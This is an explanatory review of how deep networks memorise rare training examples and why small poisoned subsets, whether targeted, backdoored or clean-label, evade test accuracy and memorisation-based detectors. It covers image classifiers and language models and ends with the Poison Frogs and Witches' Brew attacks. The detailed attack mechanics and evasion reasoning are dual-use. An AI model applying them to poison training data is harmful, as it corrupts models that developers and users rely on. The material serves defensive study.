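# Memorisation of Small Poisoned Subsets by Deep Networks, and Why Subtle Manipulations Evade Detection

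## The basic ideas of memorisation, poisoning and detection

A deep neural network learns from examples, which are inputs paired with the outputs the network should produce. A training algorithm adjusts the network until its outputs match those in the examples. Most of what the network learns is general, so training on thousands of labelled photographs of cats lets it label new ones. *Memorisation* means that the network gives a training example its label because that example was in the training set, not because of what the network learned from other examples. Memorisation matters most for *atypical examples*, which few others resemble. An atypical example may be rare but correctly labelled (a hairless cat, say), labelled wrongly by mistake, or planted deliberately.

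In *data poisoning*, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes errors the attacker chose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. Researchers have since poisoned spam filters, malware detectors, image classifiers and language models. The attacks that are hardest to notice rely on memorisation. A large network can fit a handful of planted examples while still treating ordinary inputs much as before. A developer cannot simply remove this ability, because it also helps with the hairless cat.

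### Loss, capacity and learned features

A network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of an email, into an output, usually a probability for each possible label. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *loss* $L$ measures how badly the output matches the label $y$ in the data. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to that label. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of research on memorisation, write training as the search for the parameters with the lowest total loss over the $n$ training examples:

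$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(f_\theta(x_i), y_i)$$

This formula does not depend on whether the label $y_i$ is correct. A mislabelled example adds its loss to the sum just as a correct one does, and the algorithm lowers that loss in the same way.

Late in training, once the network fits the ordinary examples, the odd ones have a disproportionate influence on the weights. The training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a few examples at a time and adjusts every weight in the direction that lowers their loss. With the logarithmic loss, the push that one example exerts on the network's score for its label is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network already gives that label. An ordinary example at $p = 0.99$ exerts a push of 0.01. An odd one at $p = 0.01$ exerts 0.99, as much as ninety-nine ordinary examples together.

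Whether the algorithm can satisfy them depends on the network's *capacity*, loosely the range of labellings it is able to fit. A network with little capacity has to get some ordinary examples wrong in order to get a strange one right. A network with capacity to spare can make an exception. (Two theorists, Manoj and Blum, have a sharper notion, memorisation capacity, which counts the irrelevant sets of inputs that a class of models can label at will while staying correct on ordinary data.)

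The natural place to look for the exception is in the *learned features*. A deep network computes its output in layers, and the learned features are the numbers that the inner layers compute for an input. The output depends on these numbers, so inputs with similar features get similar outputs. If few ordinary inputs share a strange example's features, the network can give that example any label without changing its answers elsewhere.

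*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) proves that a network with a single hidden layer and $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labelling of $n$ distinct inputs that consist of $d$ numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line, so that each becomes a different single number, and sorts them. It uses $n$ hidden units, each of which outputs zero below some threshold and rises in a straight line above it. One threshold is placed below each input and above the previous one, so each input switches on exactly one more unit than the input before it. The output weights can then be set in order, each chosen to get the next label right. Later weights don't disturb earlier labels, because their units are still at zero there. The total is $d$ numbers for the line, $n$ thresholds and $n$ output weights.

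### The random-label experiment

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary training finds such weights, since their existence does not guarantee that it will. Their experiment became the standard demonstration of memorisation in deep networks. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, and replaced every training label with a random one. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled as an aeroplane or a frog. Because no rule connected the images to the labels, a network could get the training labels right only by memorising them. They trained several networks on both the true and the random labels, using the same training settings, and did the same with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes.

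| Network and dataset | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

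The small Inception network, an image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters, fitted all 50,000 random labels. Its test accuracy necessarily fell to the level of guessing among ten classes. Training on random labels took longer than training on the true labels by only a small constant factor. The usual methods for limiting overfitting did not reliably prevent the networks from fitting random labels. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still reached 91.18% accuracy on random training labels, though AlexNet, one of the CIFAR-10 networks, failed to fit random labels under weight decay.

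Wholly random labels are an extreme case, and the resulting classifier is easy to notice because it can only guess on new data. The same paper includes a variation closer to poisoning, in which Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels and raised that fraction step by step. At every level the networks fitted the whole training set, including the wrong labels, and test accuracy declined steadily instead of collapsing. The networks had learned the pattern in the correct labels and also stored the wrong ones. For this reason, Usynin and colleagues distinguish memorisation from overfitting. Overfitting is a gap between average performance on training data and on new data. Memorisation concerns single examples, and a network can memorise many of them while its average performance stays good. The memorisation score of an example is the probability that a trained network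 gives it its assigned label when it was in the training set, minus that probability when it was left out.

Theorists still disagree about why networks that can fit noise also generalise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if these networks were effectively simple enough to explain their good test results, they should have failed to fit random labels. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that this is less mysterious than it seems, because a simple polynomial can also fit noise perfectly and still predict well on structured data. Neither side disputes that networks can do both, which is what matters for poisoning.

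Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) later measured capacity in *How much do language models memorize?* by training language models on random strings, where there is nothing to generalise from. The models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeats the measurement with random labels on another family of models and reports about 0.78 bits per parameter. The constant therefore depends heavily on the set-up, but in both cases the total grows roughly in line with the number of parameters. At the lower rate, a model with 1.65 million parameters would hold about 1.3 million bits, well above the roughly 166,000 bits in 50,000 random labels across ten classes. Both measurements used transformers, the architecture behind language models, so they are only a rough guide for image networks.

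Large language models are a harder case because they lack the capacity to store all their training text. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the text. On real text, they found that models memorise until they are full, then increasingly replace details of single examples with reusable patterns. Most documents must therefore go unmemorised. But a few pages of planted text would take up only a tiny fraction of 3.6 gigabytes, and a finding about the average document may not hold for a very unusual one.

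### Kinds of poisoning

Some attackers want to ruin a model altogether. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early attack on spam filters in which the planted spam contained long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that the trained filter began to block legitimate mail as well. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, call such attacks indiscriminate. Users notice them quickly. The two quieter kinds are these:

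- *Targeted poisoning* changes the prediction on one or a few chosen inputs. A dishonest bidder for a contract might want a rival's bid, one particular email, to land in the customer's spam folder. The rival writes and sends the email as he would have done anyway. Only the filter's training data has changed.
- A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a *trigger*, a pattern or phrase that switches it on. A spammer might get a filter to treat an odd phrase as a mark of legitimate mail, and then write the phrase into every message he sends.

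*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) distinguishes backdoor attacks, in which the attacker must also alter the input when the model is used, from triggerless targeted attacks, in which the attacker leaves the input unchanged. This matters to a defender because the poisoned examples behind a backdoor usually have something in common that a detector can look for, whereas a targeted attack may be aimed at a single email that only the attacker can identify.

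Either kind of poison can carry wrong or right labels. If the spammer gets obvious spam into the training set with the label "legitimate", anybody who reads it can see the error. A *clean-label poison* is an example whose label looks correct to a human, such as an ordinary newsletter, labelled "legitimate", that contains the odd phrase. Checking labels will not expose it. Vassilev and colleagues regard this as the realistic case wherever outsiders supply the examples and somebody else labels them, as when people submit files to a malware database and antivirus software assigns the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than mislabelled ones.

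The size of an attack can mean its *poison count*, the absolute number of poisoned examples, or its *poison fraction*, their share of the training set. Ten poisoned emails are one in a thousand in a set of 10,000 and one in a million in a set of 10 million. It is not obvious which of the two numbers determines whether an attack works, and the answer matters a good deal to anyone who trains on very large datasets.

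### Why test accuracy does not help

Developers normally judge a network by its accuracy on held-out data, which are examples they kept out of training. This test can detect indiscriminate attacks but not targeted attacks or backdoors, because those cause errors on inputs that the test set does not contain.

Suppose that one email in a million would trigger the planted error, and that the test set holds 10,000 emails. The chance that the test set contains no such email is about 99%. If it does contain one, measured accuracy drops by a hundredth of a percentage point. That drop is too small to detect, because the sampling error of an accuracy near 86%, measured on 10,000 examples, is about a third of a percentage point. Even the one-in-a-million rate favours the defender, since an attacker can invent a trigger that never occurs in natural mail, in which case a larger test set does not help.

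The problem gets worse if the developer takes the test set from the same contaminated collection. A mislabelled poisoned email in the test set carries the attacker's label, so the filter is marked correct when it makes the planted mistake. Training accuracy is no better as a guide. In the random-label experiment, training accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 100% with both true and random labels.

Attackers have good reason to keep test accuracy high. Cinà and colleagues point out that a dishonest contractor who trains a model for a customer must deliver one that passes the customer's validation. Good test results are therefore to be expected from a successful attack as well as from a healthy model. An early defence for spam filters has a related weakness. It discarded any training example that lowered accuracy when added, but a poisoned example that affects only one email passes this test easily if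 that email is not among those used to measure accuracy.

### Where a defender can look

If the errors do not show in ordinary use, a defender has to look for other traces of poisoning. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes the general aim of detection as finding some way in which poisoned examples, or the parameters of a poisoned model, differ from clean ones. A defender can look for this difference in three places.

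Before the final training, the defender can search the *training data* for examples that stand out, either in their raw form or in the features a network learns from them, and remove them. During the *training run*, the defender can watch how the network learns to fit each example, or change the procedure so that no small group of examples has much effect. Once there is a *finished model*, the defender can inspect its parameters, try to reconstruct a trigger from its behaviour, repair it without knowing exactly what is wrong, or screen the inputs that users send to it.

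A company that collects its own data and trains its own network can look in all three places, but others can't. A company that downloads a finished model and trains it further on its own data usually sees nothing of the original data or the original training run. A customer who hires a contractor to do the training receives a model and has to rely on the contractor's account of what went into it.

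Two other things can help a defender a great deal. One is a *clean reference set*, a small set of examples that the defender knows to be unpoisoned. It shows the defender what normal looks like, though it will not contain the trigger. The other is knowing which behaviour to worry about. A bank worried about fraudulent invoices can watch how its filter treats invoices without knowing the trigger. A defender with neither does not know what normal looks like or what kind of deviation to look for, and a detection method that assumes one of them may be useless to somebody who has only the model.

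### Measuring attacks and detectors

The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered or targeted inputs on which the planted behaviour appears. It should be compared with the rate for an unpoisoned model. If an unpoisoned filter already lets through 5% of the spam that contains the odd phrase, a success rate of 6% means the poisoning had little effect. For targeted poisoning, where there may be only one input, researchers have to repeat the whole attack with different targets to measure a rate. *Clean accuracy* is accuracy on ordinary inputs without a trigger. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) says that targeted clean-label attacks can be especially hard for data-cleaning defences to detect, in part because clean accuracy barely changes.

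The share of poison a detector catches means little without its *false positive rate*, the share of clean examples, or clean models, that it wrongly flags. Suppose a training set of a million documents contains 100 poisoned ones, and a detector catches all 100 with a false positive rate of 1%. It also flags about 10,000 clean documents, so only about one in a hundred flagged documents is poisoned. The developer can discard every flagged document, but this very likely removes many of the rare, correct examples that the network needed to memorise. Someone could instead read all 10,100 documents, but that does not help much if the poison is clean-label. The fewer the poisoned examples, the lower the false positive rate must be for the flags to be useful.

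## Measuring which training examples a network memorises

A developer who wants to discard suspicious training examples needs to know which ones the network memorises and how much removing them would harm the model. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) precisely defines what it means to memorise a label and argues that accurate learning often requires it. The argument is relevant to poisoning because it applies to worthless examples as well as useful ones.

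### The long-tail argument

Feldman, a computer scientist then at Google, treats a class such as "bird" as a mixture of many subtypes, such as different species photographed from different angles, in foliage or against the sky. A few subtypes are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. The learning algorithm is not given the frequency of each subtype. Feldman also assumes that it cannot predict the labels of many subtypes well until it has trained on at least one example of each.

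When subtype frequencies have a long tail, some subtypes will appear exactly once in a training set of $n$ examples. If the learner doesn't fit such an example, it will probably also get other members of that subtype wrong. How much this matters depends on the subtype's true frequency. If the frequency is far below $1/n$, the example was a fluke and fitting it brings practically no benefit. If it is around $1/n$, the subtype will keep appearing in new data, and fitting the one example lowers the error rate by about $1/n$. That gain is tiny, but a long tail contains many such subtypes.

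The learner can't distinguish the fluke from the useful example because the training data contains only one example of each subtype, so it has to fit both or neither. Fitting the fluke does little harm, since its subtype rarely appears again, so the best policy is to fit every singleton.

Feldman's main theorem puts a price on refusing:

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \text{lowest achievable error} \;+\; \tau_1 \cdot \mathbb{E}[\text{number of singletons the learner gets wrong}]$$

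$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2 (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha (1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a randomly chosen subtype. The chance of seeing that subtype exactly once is proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$, so $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subtype that has been seen once. Feldman calculates $\tau_1$ for 50,000 examples and 50,000 subtypes, where the $i$-th most common subtype has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. Then $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$, and about 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on singletons gets nine in ten of them wrong, which adds $0.17 \times 0.9 \times 0.47$, or about 7 percentage points of error. The best possible learner has an error of about 15%.

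The result extends to data with some wrong labels. The learner should still fit a singleton as long as its given label is the most likely to be correct, although the expected gain is smaller. The same reasoning does not apply to a mislabelled example when the data contains many similar examples with correct labels, because the learner can infer the right label from them.

Part of this reasoning fails when there is an attacker, because fitting a fluke is harmless only if its subtype stays rare after training. An attacker who has planted a strange example can make sure that similar inputs appear later. The training algorithm cannot account for this when fitting the data.

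Feldman's model is abstract, and its conclusion depends on how many rare subtypes a dataset contains and how unpredictable their labels are. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) describes a later information-theoretic proof that singletons must be memorised, but says it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman, arguing that memorising rare examples can also help a model with new combinations of them.

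### The memorisation score and the influence score

Feldman's memorisation score compares networks trained with and without the example:

$$\text{mem}(A, S, i) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x_i) = y_i] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i) = y_i]$$

Here $A$ is the training algorithm, $S$ is the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ is $S$ without example $i$, and $h$ is the trained network. The probabilities are taken over the randomness in training, such as the initial weights. Suppose an attacker plants one strange email with the label "legitimate". If networks trained with the email label it legitimate 95% of the time, and networks trained without it do so 5% of the time, its score is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90.

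The influence score applies the same comparison to the prediction on another input, $x'_j$:

$$\text{infl}(A, S, i, j) = \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S)}[h(x'_j) = y'_j] \;-\; \Pr_{h \leftarrow A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x'_j) = y'_j]$$

The memorisation score is thus the influence of an example on itself. A poisoned example does damage through its influence on other inputs. If a network memorised the strange email but treated every other email exactly as before, the attacker would gain nothing.

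Large networks fit nearly all their training examples, so the probability that a network predicts an example's label when trained on that example is usually close to 1. The memorisation score then mostly depends on how well the rest of the data predicts the label. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) objects that the score therefore measures generalisation, not memorisation. It compares Feldman's score with how accurately a network can reproduce random labels attached to the training examples, and finds no correlation between the two on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The objection to the word "memorisation" seems fair, but the score is still sensible for finding poison, since the rest of the data usually does not predict a planted wrong label.

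Computing the score directly is impractical. Estimating it with a standard deviation of 0.1 requires, for each example, about 100 training runs without that example. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, so it would require about 5 million runs.

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, found a method that needs much less computation. They trained a network on a random 70% of the training set and recorded which label it gave to every example, including the 30% it had not seen. They did this 4,000 times for CIFAR-100 and 2,000 times for ImageNet. Each CIFAR-100 photograph was therefore in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from about 1,200. Its score is the difference between how often the two groups labelled it correctly. The method saves computation because every network contributes to the score of every example. Their error bound implies that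 the error in each score has a standard deviation of at most about 0.035 for CIFAR-100 and 0.05 for ImageNet.

This estimates the effect of an example when a random 30% of the data is also missing, which is slightly different from Feldman's quantity. The difference hardly matters for isolated examples.

### What image classifiers memorise

Memorisation was common. On CIFAR-100, 18,099 of the 50,000 training photographs had a memorisation score above 0.25, and on ImageNet about 32% scored 0.3 or more. Photographs with scores near 0 were typical members of their class, while those with scores near 1 were atypical, highly ambiguous or mislabelled.

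Feldman and Zhang then tested whether these examples improved test accuracy. Removing the 32% from ImageNet lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen photographs lowered it by about 2.6. On average, the memorised photographs, even counting the mislabelled ones, contributed more to accuracy than ordinary ones, many of which were redundant.

To find which test examples benefited from memorisation, they looked for pairs of training and test examples from the same class in which the training example had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test example.

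| | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Different test examples in these pairs | 888 (8.88% of the test set) | 1,462 (2.92%) |
| Test examples strongly influenced by a single training example | 774 | 1,298 |

The CIFAR-100 pairs involve at most 1,015 training photographs, about 2% of the training set. When Feldman and Zhang trained without them, test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 influenced test photographs fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Nearly all the benefit of a memorised photograph went to one or two test photographs that looked like it. A planted example with the same narrow reach would change the answer on a few similar inputs and barely change overall accuracy.

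Some of this reflects how people assembled the datasets. Influences above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session, and CIFAR-100 has many of those. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar photographs from different sources, as expected from the long-tail argument.

A high score therefore does not separate poison from rare genuine data. The planted email scores 0.90, and a hairless cat could easily score the same. Usynin and colleagues suggest that a useful rare example, unlike a worthless one, improves the prediction on at least one test example. This might distinguish the two, but checking it requires a test example of the same rare subtype, which the developer may not have. The developer could instead discard every high-scoring example, but at a threshold of 0.25 this would have removed more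 than a third of CIFAR-100's training set.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a faster method. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its learned features fixed, and retrained only the last layer on the random subsets. This cut the training time by a factor of 720, but it found only 38 memorised examples instead of 18,099. Most of the memorisation had happened in the features. In the fully trained network, the features of memorised examples were already close to those of other examples with the same label, so the last layer did not have to memorise them. A mislabelled example may therefore look quite normal in the features of a network that has memorised it.

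### Language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) adapted the score to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. Because a document has no label, they measured accuracy as the share of its tokens (words or parts of words) that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. For each of three text collections, they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, training each model on a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents.

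Tables, lists, text in capital letters and multilingual documents scored highest. News reports of specific events scored in the middle, and pages written to a template scored low. Photographs showed a similar pattern. Unlike with photographs, though, the hardest documents also scored low, because the models could not learn them even when they were in the training set. Many of these were garbled or in a foreign language. A low score can thus mean that a document is too easy to need memorising or too hard to learn.

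These models went through their data 60 times, far more than is usual for large training sets, so the size of their scores is weak evidence about current systems. The score is also hard to compute for those systems. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method needs the original training data and repeated retraining, and offers an approximation that compares the loss on a training string with the loss on unseen strings of similar frequency. *TRAP* (2026), a paper on privacy, shows that a single pair of models can be enough in principle. If one trains on a random half of the data and the other does not see that half, the difference between them is correct on average for each document. But the result for any one document also depends on chance in the split and in the two training runs, which makes it too noisy to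 be much help in finding a handful of documents.

*Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a smaller dataset, memorisation varies so much between examples that averages are misleading. A low average therefore does not rule out that a model has memorised a particular poisoned document.

### Cheaper substitutes for retraining

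Influence functions, an old idea from statistics, use derivatives of the loss to estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the network. They rest on assumptions that deep networks violate, and Usynin and colleagues report that the estimates agree poorly with actual retraining, with agreement apparently worsening as networks get larger and deeper. *Delta-Influence* (2024) tested a current version on poisoned deep networks and found that, in its plain form, it did not accurately identify the poisoned examples.

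A more successful substitute is the curvature of the loss around an example. An ordinary photograph of a dog lies among inputs that the network also labels "dog", so a small change to its pixels makes little difference. If the network has memorised a dog photograph with the label "frog", there is a small "frog" region around it, surrounded by "dog", and the loss bends sharply nearby. Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023), in *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measure this by shifting every pixel slightly up or down at random and recording how much the slope of the loss changes:

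$$\text{Curv}(x) = \frac{1}{kT} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \left\| \frac{\partial \left( L_t(x + h v_i) - L_t(x) \right)}{\partial x} \right\|^2$$

Each $v_i$ is a random pattern of $+1$ and $-1$, $h$ is the size of the shift, $k$ is the number of patterns, and $L_t$ is the loss after pass $t$ through the data. The measure averages over all $T$ passes because curvature rises while the network is learning to fit the examples and falls later, when the network is so confident in its answers that small shifts barely affect the loss.

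This method needs one training run instead of thousands. Its scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet (1 would mean that the two sets of scores are proportional). These figures are slightly weaker evidence of agreement than they appear, because two unrelated lists of random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75, though the baseline is lower for skewed scores like these.

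The better evidence comes from a test in which Garg and colleagues changed some labels at random and ranked all the training examples by curvature. The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen mislabelled example ranks above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing would give 50%. Confident Learning is an existing method that looks for label errors by training on part of the data and predicting the rest.

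| Dataset | Share mislabelled | Curvature | Confident Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1% | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| MNIST | 10% | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 97.4% | 92.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 92.9% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 90.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10% | 84.3% | 84.6% |

Curvature performs best when errors are few, which is the case that matters here. But 90.9% on CIFAR-100 still means that, on average, about 4,500 of the 49,500 clean photographs rank above a mislabelled one. The ranking is good enough to decide which photographs to check first, but too imprecise to delete them automatically.

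Curvature also revealed duplicates with conflicting labels, which Feldman and Zhang's scores had missed. In one setting, 36 of the 60 CIFAR-100 photographs with the highest curvature were such duplicates. For instance, the same picture appeared once as "girl" and once as "baby". Duplicates with the same label did not stand out, because they do not conflict with each other. The randomly changed labels in the test were scattered across the dataset, so the results do not show how well curvature would find a cluster of similar planted examples with the same wrong label.

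Other substitutes need even less computation. Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Memorization Estimation*, add up an example's loss over the whole of training, which computes that loss anyway. They report that this takes four orders of magnitude less computation than Feldman's approach, which retrains networks with and without the example, and that it achieves state-of-the-art results on mislabelled and duplicate examples. *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients* uses the gradient of the loss in a similar way. Both methods work because networks tend to learn memorised examples later than the rest. For language models fine-tuned to classify text, *Predicting memorization within Large Language Models fine-tuned for classification* (2024) interrupts training once the median loss has dropped by about 95% and checks which labels fit badly with the features learned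 so far.

None of these methods directly measures the effect of leaving an example out of training, so each needs testing on the kind of model it will be used on. In *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested curvature on image generators. The average curvature over the training set rose with the share of generated images that copied a training image. But the curvature of an individual image did not predict how often the model copied it, and a defender needs predictions for individual examples to find the bad ones.

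### How similar examples hide one another

So far the planted email has been alone. Suppose instead that the attacker plants 50 similar emails, all labelled "legitimate". With all 50 in the training set, the network gives each of them that label 98% of the time. Take one away, and the network still gives it that label 97% of the time, because the other 49 teach the same lesson. (All the figures here are invented for illustration.)

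| Planted emails | Removed | Planted label with them | Planted label without them | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | that one | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 50 | one of them | 98% | 97% | 0.01 |
| 50 | all of them | 98% | 5% | 0.93 |

The attack with 50 emails is slightly stronger than the attack with one, but each email now scores only 0.01, about what an ordinary newsletter would score. The 50 scores add up to 0.50, well below the group's real effect of 0.93. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), a survey, describes a general pattern in which removing one of several similar examples tends to matter more as more of the others are removed. A leave-one-out score measures only the first removal, which has the smallest effect.

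Feldman and Zhang's random subsets don't solve this problem, because a random 70% of the data still contains about 34 of the other 49 emails. The chance that it contains none of them is less than one in $10^{25}$.

Something close to this happens in real models. Among the news articles that Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues studied, about 38,000 had near-duplicates, and among these the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of $-0.39$. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, tested the effect directly. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 came from 100 questions that each had five versions of the answer, differing by a single token. The average influence of an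 example on itself, measured here as a change in loss, was 1.410 for the unique examples and 0.495 for those with near-duplicates. Yet when prompted with the question, the models reproduced the near-duplicated answers much more closely, scoring 0.363 against 0.070 on a standard measure of text overlap. Five versions of an answer were enough to lower its memorisation score even though the models reproduced it better.

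Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, found the same problem in a poisoning experiment on CIFAR-10. They removed increasing fractions of the training set at random and measured how strongly the network favoured the attacker's label on a poisoned test image. Removing up to half of the training set made no difference. Every example, poisoned or not, had an influence close to zero when measured against the full training set.

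A low score therefore does not clear an example. It can mean that the example is ordinary, or that it has company.

Some methods look for training examples that belong to a group of similar ones. Meeus and colleagues computed the influence of every example on every other. For a unique example, the largest influence was on average about nine times the second largest, while for one with near-duplicates the ratio was only 1.3. This measure also pointed to real near-duplicates in CIFAR-10, but it does not distinguish innocent near-duplicates from planted ones. Lin and colleagues instead average the effect of adding an example to random subsets of many different sizes. In a small subset, a poisoned example may be one of very few of its kind, so its effect is visible. If only a few examples matter, the number of networks the method needs grows with the logarithm of the training set's size. But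 the method needs a particular wrong prediction to explain, which a developer who has not noticed an attack does not have.

Scoring whole groups directly would solve this problem if the defender knew which groups to score. There are about $10^{170}$ ways to choose 50 examples from 50,000, so the defender needs a reason to group particular examples, and a shared source is an obvious one. Lin and colleagues extend their method to groups such as everything from one website or contributor, which would expose the 50 emails if they all came from the same sender. If they came from 50 different senders, the defender would have to group them by their content or by how the network processes them.

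## Changing the prediction for one chosen image

An attacker who controls the labels can easily change one prediction by adding the target image to the training set with the wrong label. The network memorises the image and gives it the same wrong label when it sees it again in use. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) studied what an attacker can do with clean-label poison alone, which rules out this method.

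The attack exploits the difference between what people see in an image and the features a network computes from it. Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish, and the attacker wants the network to classify it as a dog. The attacker alters a photograph of a dog so slightly that people still see a dog, but the network's learned features for it are close to those for the fish. A labeller correctly labels it "dog". To fit this example, the network has to assign "dog" to a small region of feature space that otherwise belongs to fish, and the target lies in that region.

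### One poisoned photograph, and then fifty

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on Inception V3, already trained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed and retrained only the last layer, as developers with little data often do. The training set contained 900 images of dogs, 900 of fish and one poisoned image. Each of 1,099 test photographs served as the target in turn, and the attack succeeded every time, with a median confidence of 99.6% in the wrong label. Clean accuracy fell from 99.5% by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two photographs in 1,099, one of which is presumably the target.

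The last layer separates the two classes with a flat boundary in feature space, and fitting the poisoned image turned this boundary by 23 degrees on average. This did little damage because the layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 examples to fit, so many different boundaries would have classified every example correctly. Shafahi and colleagues caution that the 100% success rate depends on this surplus of weights. A memorisation score could still reveal the poison. A network trained without the poisoned image would classify it as a fish, so its score would be close to 1, and estimating it would take fairly little compute because only one layer has to be retrained.

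The attack became much harder when all the layers could change. When Shafahi and colleagues further trained a small pretrained network on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image failed. Training corrected the early layers, which moved the poisoned image's features back among those of its own class and left the target's features where they were. With 50 poisoned images made from different photographs, training no longer separated all of them from the target, and the target's features moved with theirs into the wrong class. The network then classified target birds as dogs about 60% of the time, with poisoned images making up 0.1% of the training data. The decision boundary hardly moved, so a defender who examined only the last layer would have found nothing unusual.

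The success rate also depended on the target. Fifty poisoned images succeeded against 53% of randomly chosen aeroplanes, but against 70% of the aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly with the least confidence.

### Networks trained from scratch

In both experiments the attacker knew the weights from which training started. A network that starts from random weights develops somewhat different features each time, and poison designed for one set of features may not work on another. *MetaPoison* (2020) reported the first clean-label attack that worked on deep networks trained from scratch. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that using this attack on ImageNet would take more than 500 days on a graphics processor, and introduced an attack that took less than four hours.

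The attack relies on the direction in which each training example pushes the network's weights. If a group of correctly labelled images together pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as a mislabelled copy of the target would, the network ends up much as if it had memorised that copy, even though the copy was never in its training set.

Geiping and colleagues prove that if the two directions stay less than 90 degrees apart and the training steps are small enough, each step makes the wrong label more likely for the target. The attacker can arrange this only for a network he has already trained, so the proof does not guarantee success on a network someone else trains. In practice, the effect did carry over to such networks. The average training step on poisoned data pushed the network towards the wrong label throughout training, whereas the average step on clean data eventually pushed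 it away from that label.

| Training data | Victim network | Poison fraction | Poison count | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 0.05% | about 640 | 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 1% | 500 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, stricter benchmark | ResNet-18 | 1% | 500 | 45–55% |
| CIFAR-10, stricter benchmark | MobileNet-V2 | 1% | 500 | 36–37% |
| CIFAR-10, stricter benchmark | VGG11 | 1% | 500 | 7–8% |

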